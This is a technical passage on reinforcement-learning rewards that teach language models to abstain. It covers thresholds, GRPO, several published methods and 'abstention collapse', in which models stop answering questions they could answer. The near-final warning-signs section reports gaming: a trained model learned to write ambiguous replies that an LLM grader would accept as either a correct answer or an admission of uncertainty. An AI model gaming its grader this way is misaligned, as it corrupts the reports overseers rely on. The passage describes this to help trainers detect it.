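If the models knew their success rates, raising the penalty from 2 to 5 would lose between 2 and 5 correct answers for each error avoided. The measured ratio is 4.8, and the ratios for the first and last steps also fall within their expected ranges. The ratio for the step from 1 to 2 is far above its range, but it rests on a difference of 0.2 percentage points in wrong answers, so it may be noise. The ratio for the first step is also understated, because 1.6% of the replies without a penalty had formatting errors, which counted as wrong, and training with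 a penalty mostly removed them.

The best penalty for training can differ from the one the application implies. Even if an error in the application cancels out two correct answers, or five, the model trained with a penalty of 1 still scores highest on these figures. It makes sense to train models at several penalties and choose among them using the application's penalty.

### TruthRL and the values 1, 0 and −1

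Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the threshold of 0.5 to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions from CRAG. Their training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against the others to the same question. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} ,$$

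where the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose that a group of eight contains two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.25, so abstaining is above average and becomes more likely, though the correct answers get a stronger push. With four correct answers and two wrong ones the mean is +0.25, and abstaining becomes less likely. The sign changes where correct and wrong answers are equally common, which is the threshold of 0.5. (Wei and colleagues describe every group with a correct answer as one that penalises abstaining, but under this formula that happens only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.)

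Each group therefore contains a fresh estimate of the success rate, and the trainer needs no labels for what the model knows. The formula also cancels the scale of the rewards, so all three ways of setting a threshold of 0.75 produce identical advantages.

The table gives the results for Llama on CRAG, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The binary reward gave 1 to correct answers and −1 to everything else. *R-Tuning* here means supervised training with "I don't know" as the target for questions where all 256 attempts failed.

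| Training | Correct, with documents | Wrong | Abstains | Correct, without documents | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention, as expected with a threshold of 0. With the ternary reward, the model gave about four percentage points fewer correct answers than with the binary reward, but it also made 20 points fewer errors with documents and 41 points fewer without them. That is a small loss for the errors avoided, similar to the first step in the worked example, probably because so many of the model's guesses had almost no chance of being right.

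TruthRL also did better than R-Tuning, a supervised method. Without documents, Qwen answered about 12% of questions wrongly after either method, averaged over four test sets, but it answered 18.6% correctly after TruthRL and only 9.8% after R-Tuning. TruthRL's abstentions were also better targeted. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which neither method trained on, the R-Tuning model abstained 91% of the time and the TruthRL model 3%.

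Wei and colleagues also tried adding labels to the ternary reward to mark questions that the original model had never got right. On those questions, abstaining earned 1 point and any other reply earned −1. The average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels, which became outdated during training.

They then varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that 0 gives the best balance:

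| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Correct minus wrong | The same, plus half a point per abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The experiment measures success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the ternary reward with 0 for abstaining, so the model trained on that reward unsurprisingly scores highest. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with half a point for abstaining scores highest. The experiment supports matching the reward to the threshold the trainer wants, but it provides little evidence about which threshold to choose.

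### How sharply behaviour depends on the reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, with four different rewards for abstaining. They used GRPO on about 8,000 questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The questions in the table come from MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, to which the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

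| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model ever abstained. This is because the formula gives a threshold of 0.25, which is also the success rate of random guessing among four options. Even a blind guess therefore earns as much on average as "I don't know". On multiple-choice questions, the threshold must be above the success rate of guessing for the reward to encourage abstaining.

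Granite's abstentions went from 7% to everything over a small range of rewards. It got about half of the questions right, so many of them may have had success rates close to 0.5, where a small change in the threshold reverses the better choice. At a reward of 0.3 it also had little to gain from answering. Abstaining on everything earns 0.30 points per question, while its mixture from the row above would have earned about 0.32. (Training with these rewards can also become unstable, which may have contributed.)

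Qwen's results are less encouraging than Jha and colleagues' conclusion that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. At a reward of 0, the model made as many errors as before training and gave ten percentage points fewer correct answers. At 0.3, its errors and correct answers both fell by 17 points. With only about 100 test questions, each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, so only the larger differences mean much.

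Granite never learned to abstain on open-ended maths problems when the reward for abstaining was −0.25. It answered 66% correctly and 34% incorrectly. Before training, it had abstained on 0.03% of such problems, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reward. To fix this, the researchers added a round of supervised training in which they replaced the answers to a random 30% of the questions with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, Granite answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

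Compared with the untrained model, this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about ten points, which is the comparison they present. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it lowered correct answers by 31 points and errors by only 8. A threshold of 0.25 justifies losing at most one correct answer for every three errors avoided. The random targets are a likely cause, since they show the model how to abstain but not when. Before starting, a trainer should check how often the model already abstains under the training prompt, to see whether supervised examples are necessary.

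### Rewards that vary with difficulty

With a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining, the incentive to choose correctly is weak near the threshold. At a success rate of 0.1, answering earns on average 0.8 points less than abstaining, but at 0.6 it earns only 0.2 more. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. It estimates the success rate $p$ as the share of correct answers among the non-abstaining responses in the GRPO group, and sets the reward to $1-2p$. Abstaining then earns 1 if all those answers were wrong and −1 if all were correct.

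They reach this value by adding up what abstaining avoids and what it forgoes. With 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, it avoids an expected loss of $1-p$ and forgoes an expected gain of $p$. But answering is still worth $2p-1$, so abstaining pays when

$$1-2p > 2p-1, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < 0.5 .$$

The threshold hasn't moved. What changes is the margin between abstaining and answering:

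$$(1-2p) - (2p-1) = 2(1-2p) .$$

Under the fixed reward, the margin of abstaining over answering is $0-(2p-1) = 1-2p$, so TIAR doubles it. At a success rate of 0.1, the margin grows from 0.8 to 1.6 points in favour of abstaining, and at 0.6 it grows from 0.2 to 0.4 points in favour of answering.

The value of answering already varies with difficulty under a fixed reward for abstaining, so Pan and colleagues are not quite right that the fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. Their reward counts the same gains and losses a second time, which strengthens the incentive to answer above 0.5 and to abstain below it. A trainer who wants a threshold of 0.75 has to change the formula. With a penalty of $w$ for wrong answers, the equivalent reward for abstaining would be $w-(1+w)p$, which keeps the threshold at $w/(1+w)$ and doubles the difference in expected reward between answering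 and abstaining.

Doubling all three rewards would also double the margin, but GRPO would cancel the change when dividing by the standard deviation. TIAR, as Pan and colleagues run it, avoids this by computing the usual advantages from rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then adding $1-2p$ to the advantage of each abstention. In the group with two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, $p$ is a third, and the advantage of abstaining rises from about 0.3 to about 0.6. The advantage doesn't exactly double in every group, but the usual advantage of abstaining and the added term always have the same sign, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

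They add the term afterwards because including it in the reward raises the group's mean on hard questions, which weakens the push toward the few correct answers. When they did include it in the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

The evidence that TIAR improves on the fixed reward is thin. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of mostly unanswerable or underspecified questions. On Llama, TIAR had the better F1 score for abstention on 17 of 31 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, TIAR would do at least this well about 36% of the time.

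Adding only 0.3 times the term did worse than adding all of it or none of it, which is hard to explain except by chance or instability. Each result comes from a single training run. The fixed-reward baseline's average accuracy is 67.1 in one comparison and 72.7 in another, a larger gap than any reported improvement. Doubling the margin is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it helps.

### Who should set the threshold

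The right penalty depends on what the answers are for. Suppose a correct answer saves someone two minutes of searching and a wrong one takes twenty minutes to repair. One error then cancels the benefit of ten correct answers, so the penalty should be 10 and the threshold 0.91. In a quiz with no deduction for wrong answers, the threshold should be 0. The person who deploys the model knows the effects of right and wrong answers much better than the person who trains it, and a general-purpose assistant has many uses at once.

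Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 would require a success rate above 99%. If a model can't distinguish the questions it gets right 95% of the time from those it gets right 99% of the time, it can only meet that requirement by answering almost nothing. A very high penalty therefore doesn't remove the need for a better signal of how likely the model is to be right.

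Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they think this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They would rather state a threshold in every prompt, even a somewhat arbitrary one. A single model could then be best for everyone if it can adjust to the stated threshold, which is impossible when the threshold is hidden.

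### Following a threshold in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained. GPT-4o reacted most strongly on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where its abstentions rose from 5% to 21% at a penalty of 100. That is still far too few for a model that should answer only when it is 99% confident. These models are no longer current, and the newer ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did adjust to the stated credit for abstaining, though not by enough.

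A large rise in abstention may come from the prompt's wording rather than the threshold. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. A trainer can catch this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking that the model never answers a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one.

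Larger models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. But the model underweighted its own confidence, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

Training one model to follow a range of penalties has had limited success. Mohamadi and colleagues drew the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each maths problem and stated it in the prompt. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. This suggests that the model trained on varying penalties mostly learned to act on the average and ignore the variation.

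Moon tried supervised training on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompts. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. Another version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when asked to reply in a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from below zero to above zero, so the failure on OLMo may not be general.

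A developer who needs several thresholds can keep several models. Mohamadi and colleagues also chain them, asking the most cautious model first and passing each question it declines to a less cautious one. On MATH, a chain of the four models trained with penalties got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using about one and a half queries per question. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong alone, so the chain added little.

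The other option is to apply the threshold outside the model. In Moon's version, the model always answers, then judges whether its answer is true, and software shows the answer only if the resulting probability exceeds the threshold. A stricter threshold therefore always means fewer answers. After Moon used labelled questions to correct the probabilities, this method answered an average of 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

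That correction has to be fitted on questions similar to the ones the model will be asked. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, at 0.75 the method scored worse than never answering. For a single application where the harm of a wrong answer is known, building the threshold into the reward is simpler. If that harm varies from user to user, the model has to give a probability that each user can compare with their own threshold.

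## Why training with this reward can collapse

The abstention threshold describes what a model would do if it maximised its expected reward. But training changes the model in many small steps, each based on a few sampled answers, and along the way the model can come to abstain on nearly everything. It then stops learning, because all of its replies earn the same reward. This is called *abstention collapse*, and it can happen even with a well-chosen threshold.

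### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO, which TruthRL uses, samples a group of $G$ replies (often eight) to each question. It computes each reply's advantage $\hat A_i$ by subtracting the group's mean reward from that reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely, and the updated model answers the next batch of questions.

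Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, write the quantity that the update increases as

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_i \hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) ,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the reply's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the software sampled it. The clipping removes the benefit of moving that ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1, so one lucky reply can't change the model too much. The last term is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the model $\pi_\theta$ drifts away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its weight $\beta$ is usually small, and Gao and colleagues used 0.001.

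### One abstention among seven wrong answers

Suppose that a group of eight contains seven wrong answers, which earn −1 each, and one abstention, which earns 0. The mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The advantages of the abstention and of each wrong answer are

$$\frac{0+0.875}{0.331} \approx +2.65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-1+0.875}{0.331} \approx -0.38 .$$

Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9 leaves this push just as strong. The mean is then −0.9875, so the abstention is 0.0875 above it, a tenth of the previous distance. The standard deviation also shrinks to a tenth, so the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. As long as abstaining earns more than a wrong answer, the size of the gap between the two rewards makes no difference in such a group.

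This can defeat the purpose of the lower reward. With −0.9 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.05, so a model with a success rate of 0.2 should answer. If it gives seven answers and one abstention, all seven answers are wrong in 21% of groups, and the abstention then gets the full +2.65. When one answer is right, the abstention's advantage is only −0.25, and when two are right it is −0.48. The average over all groups of this kind is about +0.22, so training makes abstention more likely. The average turns negative only above a success rate of about 0.24, nearly five times the intended threshold. (With 0 for abstaining, the threshold stays at 0.5, because groups with more right answers and groups with more wrong ones mirror each other.)

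If all eight replies are abstentions, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model abstains on a question 99% of the time, 92% of its groups for that question are all abstentions. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore rarely produces the correct answers that could train it to answer again.

### Early collapse and the KARL remedy

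Gao and colleagues saw this collapse while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions from real web searches. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the share of correct answers dropped early at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

To find the cause, they sampled eight replies per question from two untrained models and sorted each group of eight by content. Most of the groups that mixed abstentions with answers had no correct answer, and abstaining has a positive advantage in every group of that kind.

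The model is supposed to abstain on questions it can't answer, but it uses the same weights for all questions. An update that makes "I don't know" more likely on a hard question can therefore also make it more likely on an easy one. Most of the questions here were hard for the model. Before training, Llama answered 38.7% of the test questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly.

KARL changes the reward and the order of training. If a group contains at least one correct answer, correct answers earn 1 and everything else, including abstentions, earns −1. If the group contains no correct answer, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. KARL thus uses the group to test whether the model currently knows the answer.

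Training then runs in two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use this reward, and the other half use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those other questions, every response in a group of only wrong answers and abstentions gets 0, so the group can't push the model toward abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

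The table shows the results for Llama. The model trained only on NaturalQuestions. TriviaQA is mostly easier, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice science test.

| Test set | Untrained: correct | Wrong | Fixed reward: correct | Wrong | KARL: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 38.7% | 55.3% | 34.9% | 11.5% | 42.7% | 16.7% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 27.1% | 61.4% | 6.3% | 67.9% | 8.6% |
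| BioASQ | 55.8% | 43.9% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.7% | 9.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7% | 18.0% | 71.9% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.9% |

KARL cut wrong answers on NaturalQuestions by 38.6 percentage points compared with the untrained model, and it also increased correct answers. On all three unfamiliar sets, wrong answers fell, while correct answers rose or fell by less than four points.

The comparison with the fixed reward is less one-sided, because KARL gave more wrong answers on every set as well as more correct ones. Part of the difference is that KARL favors answering at lower success rates. If the other seven replies in a group are all answers, abstaining has the higher expected KARL reward only when $(1-p)^7 > p$, which means a success rate $p$ below about 0.2. With the fixed reward, the threshold is 0.5.

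On BioASQ the exchange is clearly good, since correct answers rose by 18.7 points and wrong ones by 5.5. On NaturalQuestions correct answers rose by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 5.2, which a trainer would reject if they considered a wrong answer three times as bad as a correct one is good. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions, KARL added 14.4 points of correct answers and 19.1 points of wrong ones, a loss even if the two count equally. On the three unfamiliar sets, Qwen gained more correct answers than wrong ones.

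Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the first stage. With the KARL reward alone from the start, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong on NaturalQuestions, close to its results with the fixed reward. But the first stage must leave some abstention in place. When all questions in that stage used the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining completely. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, so the model never started abstaining again.

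### The collapse law

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this kind of training can silence a model even without the division by the standard deviation. They treat abstention as a gate. The model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, and training adjusts $v$. With a penalty of $w$ for wrong answers and 0 for abstaining, the gradient on $v$ is

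$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\Big[\,p(1+w) - w \;-\; \beta\,(v - v_0)\Big] ,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value. The first part of the bracket is the expected reward for answering, and the second comes from the KL penalty, which should pull the model back toward its starting behaviour. Both are multiplied by $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 at 0.01%. So the pull back fades at the same rate as the reward signal.

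The KL penalty is also too weak to stop the model from always abstaining. It is averaged over what the model currently writes, so answers the model no longer gives contribute almost nothing. If the starting model abstains 12% of the time, always abstaining gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.12) \approx 2.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, this lowers the reward by about 0.02, which is less than a model usually gains by no longer guessing. A bonus for varied output weakens in the same way. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help in theory, since the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

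If each question had its own gate, training would still end up close to the right threshold. The proof needs three conditions for collapse:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the average success rate is below the threshold.
- The gates depend on shared parameters and a bounded signal of confidence, so hard questions can drag down the answer rate on easy ones.
- Abstaining is something the model does during training, as one of its possible replies.

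Under these conditions, and some technical ones that a trainer can check from the logs, the mean reward rises toward 0, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. A reward curve that climbs from −0.4 to almost 0 may therefore reflect a model that says almost nothing, rather than real progress. The model can eventually learn to answer questions where answering has a positive expected reward again, but this may take longer than any realistic training run.

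The proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model, because Che and colleagues extend it to full written replies only if separate parameters produce the answers and the refusals. Their experiments fill part of that gap. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, and required the model to begin each reply with a single token marking it as an answer or a refusal. The update subtracted a mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

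In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When the researchers made the model answer anyway, it still got 94–97% right. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from hard questions made the model stop answering easy questions it could still answer correctly. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost none of the easy questions for about 6,000 more, and then recovered on most of them.

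Dividing by the standard deviation creates a further problem once answers are rare. Suppose seven replies abstain and one answers, with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. The lone answer's advantage is +2.65 if it's right and −2.65 if it's wrong, whatever the penalty. At a success rate of 0.6, the answer loses 0.6 points on average, but its average advantage is +0.53. The success rate above which training favors answering has fallen from 0.75 to 0.5, so on questions between those rates, training encourages the guesses that the penalty was meant to stop.

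A common fix for uninformative groups is to discard them and sample replacements. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't change the average update from the reward per sampled reply, so it can't repair the collapse. It also weakens the KL penalty per reply, because the penalty applies once per step and each step now uses many more replies. With groups of eight and an answer probability of 0.001, it is about 125 times weaker.

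The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which measures how well the confidence fits the outcome. After training, software withholds answers below a chosen confidence. Because the model can't stop answering during training, the training signal doesn't fade. On the same mixture, the share of questions above the cut-off rose from 47% to about 80% for the small model, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In these runs, though, the confidence came from a separate linear readout of the model's internal state, and no test has shown whether a confidence that the model writes out would work as well.

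### Why some runs don't collapse

Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL and TIAR could use fixed rewards without the model learning to abstain on every question. Both methods set the penalty to 1, where the threshold is already 0.5, so the division can't change it. Their training data, some of which included retrieved documents, may also have been easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points.

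The second reason fits TruthRL's results with documents, where Llama started with more correct answers than wrong ones. It fits less well without documents, where wrong answers slightly outnumbered correct ones at the start, yet the trained model abstained on only 45% of questions. Gao and colleagues' fixed-reward model also started with a majority of wrong answers, and the version they report abstained on 54% of NaturalQuestions. So losing points on average seems to make collapse possible but not certain. Forcing the choice on the first token may also make collapse faster than free-form refusals would, but Che and colleagues didn't test free-form refusals.

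### Agents that search

The risk is greater on long tasks, because a correct answer takes many steps and a refusal takes one. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several facts, using up to 20 rounds with a Wikipedia search tool. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small amount for refusing. They started reinforcement learning either directly or after training the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

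Without those examples, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing produced 99.9% refusals. Doubling the rewards 1, 0.05 and 0 and subtracting 1 gives 1, −0.9 and −1, the same case as in the worked group. These rewards are meant to favour refusing only when the success rate is below 0.05, but when no answer in a group succeeds, a lone refusal gets the largest possible advantage. In the groups of 16 that Zhang and colleagues used, that advantage is +3.87, and training favours refusing on average up to a success rate of about 0.16. An agent that can't search well yet is probably below that on many questions. This collapse may not require the first condition of the collapse law, since Zhang and colleagues had removed questions on which every attempt failed.

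AWA-RL sets the reward for refusing separately for each question. It first estimates the success rate $p$ using a model trained without any reward for refusing, and counts very low values as 0.05. The basic reward for refusing is then $1-p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, refusing earns 0.21, so answering is better.

An answer earns an average reward of $p$, so the threshold is where $p$ equals $1-p^{\gamma}$, at a success rate of about 0.25. Zhang and colleagues instead explain the balance by comparing $p^{\gamma}$ with $1-p^{\gamma}$, which would put the threshold at 0.03.

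A second adjustment computes the expected number of refusals in each batch and lowers the reward for refusing when there are more. If the expected rate is 30% and the actual rate is 65%, the reward drops from 0.21 to −0.39. Refusing then scores lower than a wrong answer, so the same groups that used to drive the collapse now counteract it. The method averages the excess over recent steps so that the reward doesn't jump with every batch.

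The table gives averages over three test sets. The shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns.

| Training | Correct | Refuses | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no reward for refusing | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| After examples, no reward for refusing | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
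| After examples, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| After examples, AWA-RL | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

With the examples, even a fixed reward of 0.2 didn't cause a collapse, so the starting skill matters as much as the reward. AWA-RL still did better, with four points more correct answers and about the same number of errors. Compared with no reward for refusing, it raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while correct answers across all questions fell by only 2.3 points. These results come from one model, and the method needs an extra round of sampling to estimate the success rates.

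Adding unanswerable questions was much harder to control. When they made up 30% of the training data and only correct answers earned a reward, the agent trained from scratch refused 52% of the test questions, while the agent that had seen examples refused under 2%.

### Stopping partway through reasoning

On long reasoning tasks, a model can also abstain partway through an answer if the attempt is going badly. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this without retraining the model, which avoids the collapse. They have the model attempt many problems, label every position in each solution by whether the final answer was right, and train a small probe to predict that label from the model's internal state. The probe then runs after every token the model generates, and generation stops when the estimated chance of success falls below the reward for abstaining.

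With exact estimates, this rule provably never earns less than always finishing or than deciding from the question alone. It can earn less than checking at a fixed later point, because some attempts look hopeless and then recover.

The gains were largest on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solves 16% of them. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain before answering or at a fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solves 43%, the figures were 91% and 75%. But abstaining this often means that, out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3-mini gives 64 correct answers instead of 160, and Qwen gives 91 instead of 430.

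Stopping early also saves computation, although less than deciding from the question alone. At an abstention rate of 10%, the method kept 63–86% of the savings of a probe that reads only the question, and at a rate of 90% it kept 92–95%. A probe trained on GSM8K's school problems worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. The threshold also reliably controlled the abstention rate, which stayed within about 1.2 points of the target on average. A trainer can therefore try this method before risking reinforcement learning, provided the model's internal state carries enough information to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

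### Warning signs and remedies

Mean reward is a poor metric to rely on alone. A trainer should also log correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and test the model during training on a fixed set of questions that the starting model reliably gets right.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward approaches the reward for abstaining while correct answers become rarer | Collapse has begun | Return to an earlier saved copy and reward only correct answers on part of the data at first |
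| Abstentions rise on the reliably answered questions | Hard questions are lowering the answer rate everywhere | Add questions the model can answer, or train a stated confidence and abstain outside the model |
| Most groups with an abstention contain no correct answer | The model lacks the skill, or the groups are too small | Train on successful examples first, and use larger groups |
| More and more groups contain only abstentions | The training signal is running out | Return to an earlier copy, since discarding these groups won't help |
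| Abstentions fall to zero | Training has no abstentions to reward | Add supervised examples or harder questions, and reward abstention on part of the data from the start |
| Changing the penalty barely changes behaviour | Division by the standard deviation hides it | Subtract the mean without dividing |
| Replies contain both an answer and "I don't know" | The model is exploiting the grader | Detect abstentions with a fixed text rule before grading the rest |

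Some of these remedies can be overdone. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of NaturalQuestions and got 51% wrong. Training with groups of four attempts made it abstain too often, because four attempts often miss an answer that the model can produce. However, groups of 16 were no better than groups of eight.

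The last sign in the table comes from their own runs. When a language model graded each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty.

The first checks have to come early, because both of Che and colleagues' models had nearly stopped answering by the tenth training step. A small KL divergence at that point does not rule out collapse.

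## Rewarding stated confidence

A model that has to answer every question can't learn to abstain every time. It gives each answer with a probability $q$ that the answer is right, such as "3 July, 1 percent". Each reader, or a later piece of software, can then choose how high $q$ must be to accept an answer.

The model has no reason to state $q$ honestly if training rewards only right answers. The trainer therefore needs a score for the probability itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome,

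$$(q - z)^2 ,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence scores 0.81, and the same answer stated with 0.3 scores 0.09.

### Why honesty and accuracy pull the same way

The reward is correctness minus the Brier score, $z - (q-z)^2$. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

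$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. If $p$ is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives $0.09 - 0.36 = -0.27$.

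Rewarding honesty doesn't discourage accuracy here, because an honest answer's expected score, $p^2$, rises with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. An honest answer also never loses points on average, so, unlike in abstention collapse, the model doesn't gain by staying silent on hard questions.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds confidence rewards by averaging ternary rewards over all abstention thresholds. A model that states a confidence of 0.3 is treated as answering at every threshold below 0.3 and abstaining at every threshold above it. Giving each threshold $t$ the weight $2(1-t)$ produces exactly the reward above.

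A drawback is that the model has less incentive to get hard questions right. The difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is $2q$, so a model that states a confidence of $q = 0.1$ gains only 0.2 by being right, compared with 1 under right-or-wrong grading.

### Scores that reward a wrong answer

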